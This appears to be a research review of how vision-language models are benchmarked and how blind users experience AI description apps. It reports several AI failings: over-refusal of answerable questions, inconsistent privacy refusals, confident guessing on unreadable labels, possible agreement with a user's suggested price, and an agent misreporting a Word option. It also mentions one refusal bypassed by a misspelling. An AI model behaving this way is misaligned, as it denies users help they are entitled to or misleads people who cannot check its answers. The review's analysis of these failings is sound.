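The scores differ by 6 to 10 points, but the rankings are similar. OpenAI's four models are in the same order in both columns. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap places in Google's table, as do the two Claude models, but less than a point separates each pair. The independent results therefore support Google's claim that its models beat Claude on this benchmark, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is 4.3 points instead of 6.6. Having fewer options would shrink the lead to about 5.5 points, because lucky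 guesses help the weaker model more, and chance could account for the rest of the reduction.

Comparing scores from different columns can be misleading. Setting OpenAI's 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol beside Vals AI's 88.21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro would put Gemini 5 points ahead. Vals AI's own scores put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Independent testers also make mistakes. Vals AI lists Grok 4.5 at 61.79%, below the older Grok 4 at 76.27%. Grok 4.5 took nearly 12 minutes per question, and timeouts or answers that hit the length limit might explain its low score. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and does not publish results affected by persistent failures.

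Two independent tests of the same model can differ as much as a developer's score and an independent tester's. *Promptception* and Vals AI both tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the four-option MMMU-Pro. The model scored 53.5% in *Promptception* with the simplest prompt, which asked for the letter directly, and 64.01% at Vals AI, where the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. The z-score for that gap is above 6, so chance can't explain it.

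Shared evaluation software removes some of these differences. VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval are open-source programs that run many vision-language models on many benchmarks, so a team can test all its models with the same questions and scoring code. Settings can still vary within each program. VLMEvalKit can extract answers by exact matching or with a language model, and LMMs-Eval allows different prompts for different models. A score from one program is therefore interchangeable with a score from the other, or with a developer's figure, only if the settings match.

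Software can also handle the statistics. Miller notes that Inspect, another evaluation program, calculates standard errors correctly. Chandrahas's evalci takes a table of marks for each question and returns the gap between two models' scores, its 95% range and the result of a paired test.

### A minimal reporting checklist

The first column of this table lists what a reader needs to interpret a score or repeat the test. The other columns show what three publishers provide with their results. Google's page also links to a separate methods page.

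| What to report | Google DeepMind, MMMU-Pro | OpenAI, ScreenSpot-Pro | Vals AI, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Name only | Name, with a footnote on Mythos | Name, with a date for some models |
| Benchmark version, split and number of questions | No | No | Four options, about 1,700 questions |
| Full prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Image size | No | No | No |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | Best of any setting | For some models |
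| Temperature and longest answer allowed | No | No | Yes |
| Tools | None | None | Not stated |
| Attempts per question | No | No | One |
| How answers were marked | No | No | Yes |
| Who ran the rival models | No | Not for this test | Vals AI ran them all |
| Standard error | No | No | About 1 point |
| Paired comparison, or answers to each question | No | No | No |

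## Testing models on photographs taken by blind people

Most of the benchmarks described so far use pictures that a sighted person took or chose, and questions written by someone who could see the pictures. A blind person who photographs a tin to ask about it cannot check whether the label faces the camera, the picture is sharp or a finger covers the lens. Some photographs taken by blind people do not contain the answer to the question asked.

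### VizWiz

Researchers usually study photographs taken by blind people with VizWiz, a dataset that grew out of a phone app of the same name. A user took a picture, recorded a question about it and got an answer from online workers, social media contacts or an image-recognition service. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions in the four years after the app came out in May 2011. The published dataset contains about 31,000 of these questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers.

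One person asked whether a foundation contained sunscreen, and another asked whether an air conditioner was set to fan, dehumidifier or cooling. The workers could answer both questions. They could not answer a question about what type of pills a photograph showed, because the image was too poor, or one about who a letter was for. The workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.

These problems rarely show up in tests on ordinary images. Those images come from the web, where people rarely upload a picture that is blurred or cuts off its subject. The people who write questions for ordinary benchmarks look at the picture first, so the answer is nearly always in it and a model can answer every question with little penalty. VizWiz questions are also spoken, and some recordings cut off the beginning or end. A high score on web photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle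 photographs taken by blind people.

To protect the people who asked, crowd workers and experts removed 7,319 questions from VizWiz, mostly because the photograph showed, or might show, private things such as faces, addressed mail, financial statements or prescriptions. The dataset therefore underrepresents the photographs where a wrong answer could do the most harm. The pictures also come from phones of the early 2010s, and newer cameras may produce fewer blurred ones.

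### What blind people want to know about a product

Before designing a test, Garg, Tang and colleagues (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2026) surveyed blind and low-vision people about what they needed. The March 2025 survey covered 86 people in the United States who already used AI tools to describe pictures. About 77% used such tools at least weekly to identify products. The most popular tools were two apps for blind people, Be My AI (used by 77%) and Microsoft's Seeing AI (70%), while 38% used ChatGPT.

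About 69% of respondents would rely mostly or only on AI to read a food label, and 45% would do so for a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. When safety mattered most, 53% preferred to rely on a sighted person. Two-thirds of those who said which step was hardest chose taking a good photograph, and most people needed two or three attempts.

The most common error participants encountered was a caption that was accurate but left out something critical. One person's app identified "beans" but not the kind of bean. Wrong details could be dangerous. Another participant's app misidentified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the participant's husband was very allergic. More than half of the participants rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

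Garg and colleagues used these answers to decide how to mark captions. A caption had to give the product, brand and variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". "A can of food" would be true but would get no credit. The sample leaned towards experienced users. Everyone in it used a screen reader and at least one AI tool, and more than 80% had a degree. People who have given up on these tools might have named other needs.

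### Four models on 1,859 product photographs

The photographs came from the training split of a VizWiz captioning dataset, where five crowd workers had recorded flaws in each picture. Garg and colleagues counted a photograph as clean if at least four workers found nothing wrong with it, and as flawed if at least four agreed on a flaw such as blur, bad framing or rotation. They kept only photographs that showed a single product and labelled each one by hand, searching online when they were unsure. This left 729 clean and 1,130 flawed photographs.

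GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 (90B) and Molmo (72B) each captioned every photograph, producing 7,436 captions in total. Four researchers marked them all without knowing which model had written each one. They accepted "soft drink" for "soda" but not "grilled chicken" for "fried chicken". On a shared sample of 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that accounts for agreement by chance.

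They marked by hand because overlap scores can miss a wrong detail and judge models can accept near misses, such as confusing Coke Zero with Diet Coke. Zhao and colleagues tested judge models that performed poorly, which supports marking by hand.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Flawed, all | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
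| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong about one in 66 clean photographs and one in four flawed ones. Many of its wrong answers were definite and plausible. GPT-4.1 identified a badly framed 12-pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models identified it as Pepsi Zero. Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup. The prompt asked for brand and variety and discouraged vague language, which may have encouraged the models to guess.

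Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct caption (the number of correct captions divided by the number of incorrect ones), to separate the effects of the flaws. For GPT-4.1, the odds were 718 to 11 (about 65 to 1) on clean photographs and 112 to 31 (3.6 to 1) on photographs whose only flaw was blur, a fall of about 94%. Across all four models, blur cut the odds by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. The survey participants likewise rated framing and blur as the most harmful flaws and rotation as the least.

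The clean and flawed photographs show different products, so some of the drop could come from the products instead of the flaws. One pair of photographs comes closer to a controlled comparison. All four models failed on a blurred photograph of a sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" cut off. When the photograph was still blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M", three of the four got it right.

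Curved labels, which participants had complained about, had no clear effect on accuracy. However, the models only had to name the product, while the complaints were partly about reading all the instructions on a rounded bottle.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were released in 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may cope better with flawed photographs. Tests on clean photographs could hardly show such an improvement, because GPT-4.1 made only 11 errors on them.

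### Why the mix of photographs matters

Llama and Molmo perform almost equally on clean photographs, with 628 and 633 correct captions out of 729. On flawed photographs, Llama leads by 90 correct captions, or eight percentage points, which is far more than chance would produce. Testing only on clean photographs would not reveal this difference.

Most of the gap comes from rotation. Across the 408 photographs in groups that involve rotation, Llama got 171 right (42%) and Molmo 95 (23%). On the other 722 flawed photographs, the two models were close, at 45% and 43%. An app that turned each picture the right way up before sending it to the model might remove much of Molmo's disadvantage, though Garg and colleagues did not test this.

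A single overall score also depends on how many of the photographs are flawed. GPT-4.1 got 1,564 of the 1,859 right, or 84%, but that number holds only for a set in which 39% of the photographs are clean. If w is the share of clean photographs, then

overall accuracy = w × 98.5% + (1 − w) × 74.9%

GPT-4.1 would score about 94% if 80% of the photographs were clean, and about 80% if only 20% were. The mix can also change which model ranks higher. Llama scores 60.6% overall and Molmo 56.0%, but Molmo would score higher if more than about 92% of the photographs were clean. The 84% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the accuracy a blind person can expect at home, where the mix depends on the person, the phone and how many times they retake the picture.

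The test also leaves out the hardest photographs. Garg and colleagues dropped every picture that at least three of the five crowd workers had found unrecognisable, then any whose product they could not confidently identify themselves. The flawed set shrank from 1,696 to 1,130 photographs during labelling, while the clean set lost none. The 74.9% is therefore GPT-4.1's accuracy on flawed photographs that sighted people could still make out. The test has no pictures that nobody can make out, for which the best reply is that the product is unreadable. It also excludes photographs with mild or disputed flaws, which probably fall between the two groups in difficulty.

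Blind people's needs shaped how the researchers marked the models' answers. Participants also wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but the researchers left these out because they could not label them reliably from the photographs. Even with this narrower task, the four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and labelling the low-quality images.

### Cultural objects, Braille and assistive devices

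Karamolegkou and colleagues also started with a survey, but covered a wider range of tasks. They recruited 106 people with visual impairments through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. About 87% of the participants used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Their main complaint was inaccuracy, and many said they had trouble checking whether a description was right. They also said the models failed to recognise Braille, unfamiliar languages and culturally specific things.

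The researchers built tests from these answers and ran each test below on seven to nine of twelve open models. The tests use different scales, so only scores within a row are comparable. A judge model scored the answers about videos and gave partial credit.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of culturally specific photographs | 47.4 | 76.9 | Qwen2-VL |
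| Turning Braille into English text | 2.0 | 73.8 | Qwen2-VL |
| Naming everyday objects in videos | 52.2 | 69.8 | Qwen2-VL |
| Naming assistive devices in videos | 20.8 | 44.2 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |
| Questions about colour, shape or number | 56.0 | 78.2 | LLaVA-Video |
| Questions about where things are | 46.3 | 64.1 | VideoChat-Flash |
| Questions the video can't answer | 7.7 | 17.7 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |

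The caption test used 324 VizWiz photographs from 60 cultures. One shows a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane, and a model described the coin as elegant, with a bird in flight. Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 did about as well on these photographs as on ordinary VizWiz ones by RefCLIPScore, which measures how similar a caption is to the image and the reference captions. However, about a third of the 100 captions the researchers read from the two models were accurate but generic, leaving out the name of a symbol, a person or a script. The score did not reflect these omissions, which survey participants had complained about.

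For the Braille test, a program drew Braille sentences as images and added blur, rotation and other distortions. The score, chrF++, measures how many short runs of characters and words the model's text shares with the correct text. Qwen2-VL scored 73.8, and no other model exceeded 10. Llama 3.2's score rose from 8.5 to about 85 after further training on up to 100,000 sentences, with most of the gain coming within the first 30,000. The weakness seems to come from too few Braille examples in training, which a developer could fix with a modest amount of further training. Computer-drawn dots are probably easier to read than raised dots on a real page, so the scores may overstate how well the models read Braille in photographs.

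The videos came from ORBIT, a collection that blind and low-vision people filmed themselves. Every model was much worse at naming assistive devices, such as a Braille display, than everyday objects, such as a remote control. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which warns a blind person that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. Only 156 clips show assistive devices, so the margin of error is up to 8 percentage points. The top three models, at 44.2%, 41.3% and 39.7%, are therefore too close to rank.

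The models did worst on 294 questions about things that the video does not show. In one example, a model was asked what was written on a parcel and replied "Amazon", although the video did not show enough to tell. LLaVA-Video, the best model at describing objects, was the worst here, with acceptable replies to 7.7% of the questions. Its average over the three kinds of question was 49.8%, almost the same as MiniCPM-V's 49.9%, although MiniCPM-V gave more than twice as many acceptable replies to unanswerable questions.

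Part of the low scores may come from the answer key. The instructions for writing these questions include "Is there an X in the image?" as an example, and the correct answer to them is always that there is not enough information. If the video clearly shows no such object, "no" is a good answer, but it would be marked wrong.

The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video did not contain the answer. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored no more than 50%. MiniCPM-V and Phi-3.5 improved greatly, but also began to decline questions they could have answered.

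### Looking at the right part of the photograph

A model can name a product correctly without reading the label, for instance by guessing from the colour of the box. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of a VizWiz photograph a model's answer depends on, using a version of the dataset in which people had marked the region that contains the answer.

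The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A segmentation program divides the photograph into regions, and the software hides different combinations of them and asks the same question each time. It treats the regions whose removal changes the answer most as the ones the model relied on. The score is the intersection over union between those regions and the marked region.

Two small open models, Gemma 3 (4B) and Qwen2.5-VL (3B), averaged only 0.45 and 0.43 on the validation split. The measuring tool accounts for some of the shortfall, since Gemma scored 0.30 on the same photographs with an older segmentation program and slightly different settings. Azim and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the low scores to the models. The averages also include both right and wrong answers, and Gemma's accuracy in a preliminary test was only 0.376. Because the study did not score the correct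 answers separately, it does not establish how often a correct answer came from the wrong part of the picture.

### Scoring a model that declines to answer

VQA accuracy credits a refusal only if it matches the crowd workers' wording, such as "unanswerable". An answer like "I can't read the label, please turn the tin" scores zero, the same as a made-up brand name.

Counting only a model's refusals on unanswerable questions can make it look more reliable than it is. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly declined 96.7% of unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable. Tests need to include both kinds of question and report how often the model refuses answerable ones.

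Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, proposed two measures for models that may decline:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = average error on the questions answered

A model can lower its risk by answering only when it is confident, but it then answers fewer questions, which reduces its coverage. One model with over 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a risk of 1%. Whitehead and colleagues defined a single measure called effective reliability. An answer that is at least partly right scores its VQA accuracy, a refusal scores 0, and a completely wrong answer scores −c, where the tester chooses c according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

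In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to nine small open models, including the recent Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, on 512 VizWiz questions, of which 166 were unanswerable. They also used their own measure, decision utility, which adds the credit for answers to the share of questions that the model rightly declined. GPT-5.6 Luna first sorted each reply into an answer or a refusal, so the wording of a refusal did not matter.

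They compared an ordinary prompt with several methods that make models more careful. One method tells the model to decline when it can't answer and, when the model is unsure of its next word, favours words that the photograph makes more likely. The table shows what happened to Qwen3-VL-8B's 512 replies, worked out from the published percentages.

| Reply | Ordinary prompt | With the method |
|---|---|---|
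| Answered, at least partly right | 258 | 179 |
| Answered, completely wrong | 226 | 116 |
| Rightly declined | 27 | 129 |
| Needlessly declined | 1 | 88 |
| Decision utility | 42.8% | 52.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-VL almost never declined and gave a completely wrong answer to 44% of the questions. The method halved the number of wrong answers, but the model then declined a quarter of the questions it could have tried to answer. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right but worded differently.

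Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty. The ordinary prompt earned 37.5 points for its answers and the method earned 27.6, so effective reliability, in points, is

ordinary prompt: 37.5 − 44.1c

with the method: 27.6 − 22.7c

The method does better when c, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is above about 0.46. But a model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than even the improved Qwen3-VL scores once c exceeds about 1.2. When c is 1, all five models for which Zhang and colleagues give detailed results score below 0 with the ordinary prompt.

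Refusing every question is also a useful baseline for decision utility. It would score 32.4% here, the share of unanswerable questions, while InternVL3.5 scored 27.9% with the ordinary prompt. Papers that report decision utility should include this baseline, just as they should include the chance level with a multiple-choice score.

Blind people should set the penalty c, and it should differ between tasks. It might be small for a wrong answer about the colour of a shirt and very large for a wrong answer about a medicine. Most of Garg and colleagues' participants made this distinction, preferring a sighted person for anything that affected their safety.

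Refusal rates from two tests are comparable only if the testers gave the models the same instruction about declining to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the standard prompt does not encourage the model to decline, while the most extreme one says that the user will go to prison if the model makes mistakes. On a separate task, recognising dishes, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the instruction changed decision utility by up to 9.3 points.

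It also matters how the questions became unanswerable. *Dr. No* (2026) uses benchmarks whose makers altered questions artificially, for example by swapping a noun or removing the correct option from the list. A model may notice that a question about a dog doesn't fit a picture of a cat and still fail to notice that a label is too blurred to read. VizWiz includes questions about unreadable photographs, a problem blind users meet every day.

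Models often don't need to refuse to write a caption, because part of the label is legible. Garg and colleagues suggest that models should leave out only the details they are unsure of. But their own marking can't reward this, because they count a caption with one missing detail as wrong, the same as one that is wrong throughout. Molmo described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets as Lemonhead candy, which is incomplete but harmless, and it got the same mark as Gemini's caption mentioning strawberries.

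A tester could instead score the product, brand and variety separately, with 1 for a correct detail, 0 for a missing or incomplete one and −c for a false one. If c is 1, Molmo's caption would score 1 and Gemini's would score −3.

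## Errors in blind people's daily use, and whether users can detect them

The researchers who marked Gemini's "sliced strawberries" as an error could see that the can held kidney beans, but a blind person alone in a kitchen can't check that way. If they notice a wrong answer, they lose a few minutes, but if they miss it, they may act on it. The error rate in daily life therefore means little unless we know roughly how many errors users catch.

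### Two weeks with a description app

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024. The Cornell University team built VisionPal, a phone app that worked much like Microsoft's Seeing AI and ran on GPT-4o. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the picture. After each use, they reported in a short survey how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. The researchers later compared the app's output with the photographs.

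The participants used the app 551 times. The opening descriptions were good, and 91.8% of them contained no invented detail. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photograph.

| Outcome | All 549 answerable questions | 156 requests to read text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| True, though sometimes incomplete | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
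| Contained something false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

The 22.2% is a share of all answerable questions, including those that got no answer. Of the 468 answers users received, 26% contained something false. The share was 46% for requests to read text or graphics and 19% for all other questions.

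Answers were less accurate than descriptions partly because they had to be more specific. A one-sentence description of a medicine box can be correct without mentioning the dose, but answering a question about the dose requires the exact number. Participants often asked about details that the opening sentence had left out, so the study does not show that conversation itself makes the model less accurate. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that training contributes, because developers tune chat models on people's ratings of answers, which may favour a plausible answer over an admission of doubt. The researchers did not test this explanation.

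Many of the errors were hard to notice. The app misread a seat number for a passenger boarding a plane, and it gave wrong cooking times, portion sizes and medicine doses. It told one participant that a piece of cheese had no blue mould on it, but a friend nearby could see the mould. It also described Braille markings on a printer that had none. About a third of its answers about the location of objects contained something false.

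The app often refused requests because the content seemed private, but it did so inconsistently. It read out a whole letter about one man's salary but refused to read similar personal details for another participant. One user got past a refusal to describe a person by accidentally misspelling the request. When text was too unclear to read, the app usually guessed in a confident tone instead of refusing, so users could infer little from its refusals about whether a photograph was legible.

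### Why trust and accuracy can part

Participants gave the app's information an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy". Their average satisfaction was 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys (6%) had one of the two lowest trust ratings.

The fairly high average rating is reasonable despite the error rate, because people rated each use as a whole and the app described most scenes correctly. Almost a third of uses had no follow-up question, and the 122 false answers can have affected at most 122 of the 551 uses, or 22%.

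The low ratings, however, typically came from people who learned of an error from another source. The passenger discovered the wrong seat number while boarding, and the friend saw the mould. If nothing reveals the error, the user has no reason to rate a false answer below a true one. Trust ratings are therefore a better measure of the errors people notice than of all the errors the model makes.

The wording of the answers also makes errors harder to detect. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports research showing that models often answer without any sign of uncertainty, even when they are guessing. One participant in the Cornell study gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers. But accurate descriptions of rooms and objects are weak evidence that an app will read a medication dose correctly.

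In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting. Poor photographs lower accuracy, but the model is also at fault if it guesses from an unreadable one.

Trust has risen, and the increase is partly justified because descriptions have also become more accurate. In an earlier diary study by the same team, which used an older captioning program, participants rated their trust at an average of 2.43 on a four-point scale. The VisionPal rating converts to 3.07 on that scale. Average description accuracy rose from 1.96 to 2.91 out of 3 between the two studies.

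### Steering a conversational assistant

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues at the University of Maryland (2026) studied how much control blind people have over what Be My AI, the description feature of the Be My Eyes app, tells them. In a lab session, 11 blind users practised ways of shaping its answers, such as asking for less detail or stating their goal. They then used the app at home for ten days, kept diaries, and discussed the results in an interview. The study collected 418 exchanges, 363 of them from the diaries.

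In a typical diary exchange, the user's input was 10 words long and the app's replies totaled 160, which take about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate. Be My AI described the whole photograph before it accepted a question, and six participants considered this a critical limitation. One of them, who was looking for her keys, had to hear about everything else in the picture first.

Most people asked questions instead of using the techniques they had practised. Eight came to prefer the technique of breaking a task into small steps, such as asking which shelf a box was on and then whether anything stood in front of it. After one participant told the app that she was blind and needed to know what was around an object, it described positions relative to nearby things instead of the edges of the photograph. The app did not save these preferences, so users had to repeat them in each new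 conversation.

About 79% of the diary exchanges were short and, according to participants, gave them what they wanted, while 15% were fairly short and failed. The other 24 exchanges ran to between 8 and 21 rounds, with mixed results. Exchanges often failed because the photograph missed the relevant part of an object, and the app gave generic advice on taking a better one, such as holding the camera steady. When information was missing or unreadable, taking more photographs solved the problem about two-thirds of the time.

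These success rates are based on the users' own judgments. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues noted that a few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. The Cornell team checked answers against photographs and rated 57% fully correct. The two studies used different apps and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the Cornell team would probably have rated some of the Maryland successes less than fully correct.

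This is almost certainly the study behind an October 2026 Digital Trends report on Be My AI, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026). The report describes a University of Maryland study in which the app often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they needed. The university, the app and the main finding all match. The headline is more negative than the participants' own assessment, since they counted most of their exchanges as successes.

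### How users check, and what checks miss

Blind people can check a description by using other senses, retaking the photograph from another angle, comparing several apps or, when the stakes are high, asking a sighted person (*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, 2025). In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users, who also relied on their memory of a place and on what they could hear.

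None of these studies measured how many of a vision-language model's errors each check catches. The closest evidence is *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), which tested an object recogniser, a simpler program that only names objects. Participants missed around half of its errors, but eight of them disagreed that spotting errors was difficult, while three strongly agreed. If VisionPal's users had also missed half of the false answers, about 13% of all the answers they received would have been errors they didn't notice.

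Blind users can detect errors by touch when the right and wrong objects feel different. One participant in the object recogniser study could tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes because broth is more liquid. Another, holding a can of apricot sparkling water and a can of mango, noticed an error only because the program called both apricot. Users can't check a printed dose, price or expiry date by touch, and requests to read such details produced the most errors in the Cornell study.

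Prior knowledge also helps users detect errors. A Maryland participant rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because the salad could not have been that old. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), people found checking easiest when they already knew the subject. But they often turn to these apps to learn something they don't know.

Asking the same app again is a weaker check. If glare made the model misread a label, it may misread it the same way again. The wording of the second question matters too. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a Maryland participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99. After such corrections the app gave the right information, but the researchers could not tell whether it had re-examined the picture or agreed with the user. Asking it to read the price again, without suggesting a number, would be a better test.

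A second app helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose each app is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If the apps instead run on similar models, are both wrong on 20% of photographs and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only about 88% of the time.

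The second situation is realistic. Xie and colleagues describe Be My AI as built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that Seeing AI has used similar models. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake, as three did with the pack of Sprite Zero. If two apps disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

Asking a sighted person is the strongest check on printed text, and several Maryland participants wanted to do this for medication. Checking everything this way would remove much of the app's benefit, and more than half of the people in the product survey rarely or never asked a sighted person to check captions. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), blind and low-vision people who believed a recogniser was right were almost as confident in its wrong outputs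 as in its right ones.

### Signals that would help users decide when to check

Major commercial aids do not indicate how reliable each answer is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news summary of a journal review. Participants in the Cornell study asked for this information. One wanted the app to say it was unsure before giving its most likely answer. Another wanted it to give its best guess about details such as eye colour, with a warning, instead of leaving them out.

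Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest pairing the warning with something the user can do. In their example, the app expresses moderate confidence that some fruit is ripe and tells the user to check its softness and smell before eating it. A similar message for a label would name the part the model could not read and explain how to turn the package.

Marking answers as doubtful is useful only if those answers are wrong more often than the others. Suppose that 26 of every 100 answers are false, as in the Cornell study, and that the app marks 40 answers as doubtful, including 20 of the false ones. A user who has a sighted person check only those 40 will catch 20 errors, and 6 of the other 60 answers (10%) will still be false. If the app marked 40 answers at random, checking them would catch only about 10 errors, and about 26% of the unmarked answers would still be false.

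Other designs help users detect errors without relying on the model's own estimate. *Surfacing Variations* presents users with the differences between several models' descriptions of the same image. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a system that let blind people explore the parts of an image by touch, which made them more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. It also points out that blind people can't use some common explanations of a model's answer, such as heatmaps laid over the picture.

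Warnings make answers longer and less pleasant to use. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites a study in which people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. The participants were crowd workers doing a visual task, so blind users who depend on the answers might judge the designs differently.

Users' ability to check a model's work matters even more when the model acts instead of describing. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent, a program that operates a computer on command, for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows desktop applications, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. When the researchers ran the same commands with four other models, Claude Sonnet came second with 48.5%, and its difference from GPT-5 was not statistically significant in a paired test. GPT-5 partly completed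 another 34% of the tasks, which can leave a document half changed. The agents invented controls that were not on the screen, left out parts of a request and stopped before the final click on "Save". One agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rates cover only the tasks people were willing to give the agent. Participants wanted the agent to explain its plan and ask for confirmation before any step that was hard to undo.

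### Reported harms

Diary studies are too small to show how often errors hurt people. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 2025 survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026). The survey covered 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without. Of these, 622 used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, including 290 blind and low-vision people. In that group, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe photographs and 76% to find out details such as what was in a can. About half used it every day.

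Among the blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) reported that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users with other disabilities and 9% of users without disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest the rate is higher because blind people can't confirm a description by eye and more often use the tools for financial or medical information. Frequency of use probably matters too, since only 9% of sighted users relied on these descriptions daily. The survey therefore does not show that a single use is twice as risky for a blind person.

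In the two cases the report details, the user caught the error in time. One person used AI to fill in tax forms that a screen reader could not handle, and a human check revealed mistakes that would have caused serious filing errors. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That error was obvious, but a wrong number of daily applications would not have been. The 21% can't include harm from errors that users never discovered, so it may understate the problem. But the question covered any past mistake, not a fixed period, so the figure is not an error rate.

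Of the users with disabilities, including blind users, 68% rated the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of users without disabilities. The disabled users may have more practice in taking usable photographs and choosing suitable tasks, or they may notice fewer errors. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

### Independence, privacy and human help

The benefits are substantial, and many come from not having to ask another person. Participants in the Cornell study used the app to sort labelled boxes before a move, check on a guide dog while on a treadmill and choose dishes from a menu. One received an inaccurate answer about the buttons above an aeroplane seat but still thought such access could be life-changing. For tasks like these, a tool that is usually right and always available can be better than waiting for help.

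Human help is the main alternative to vision-language models. Be My Eyes connects users by video with untrained volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained professionals. In a 2023 study by the American Foundation for the Blind, almost two-thirds of participants used such services in daily life. Almost half had tried Be My AI, and nearly all of those praised something about it, though one would not rely on it for crucial tasks.

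None of these studies had sighted helpers and a model answer the same questions, but the Cornell data allow an indirect comparison. Sighted researchers thought 549 of the questions could be answered from the photograph. A careful helper with the same photograph could in principle have answered them all, though a hurried volunteer would do worse. VisionPal gave a fully correct answer to 57%. A live helper can also ask the user to move the camera, which VisionPal's single photographs did not allow.

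People also value reading private documents without showing them to anyone. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 60% of users of description tools would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive information if the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, 17% of disabled users would choose it, compared with 28% of users without disabilities. An app that runs on a commercial model normally has to send the photograph to a company's servers, so its privacy depends on what the company keeps.

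Be My AI and Seeing AI advise against photographing personal information, but blind people sometimes include it by accident or need to ask about it, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025). In the Cornell study, 91 of the 551 uses involved sensitive content such as medical labels, financial letters or faces. When the app refused to read a letter for privacy reasons, the participant's only other option was often to show it to another person.

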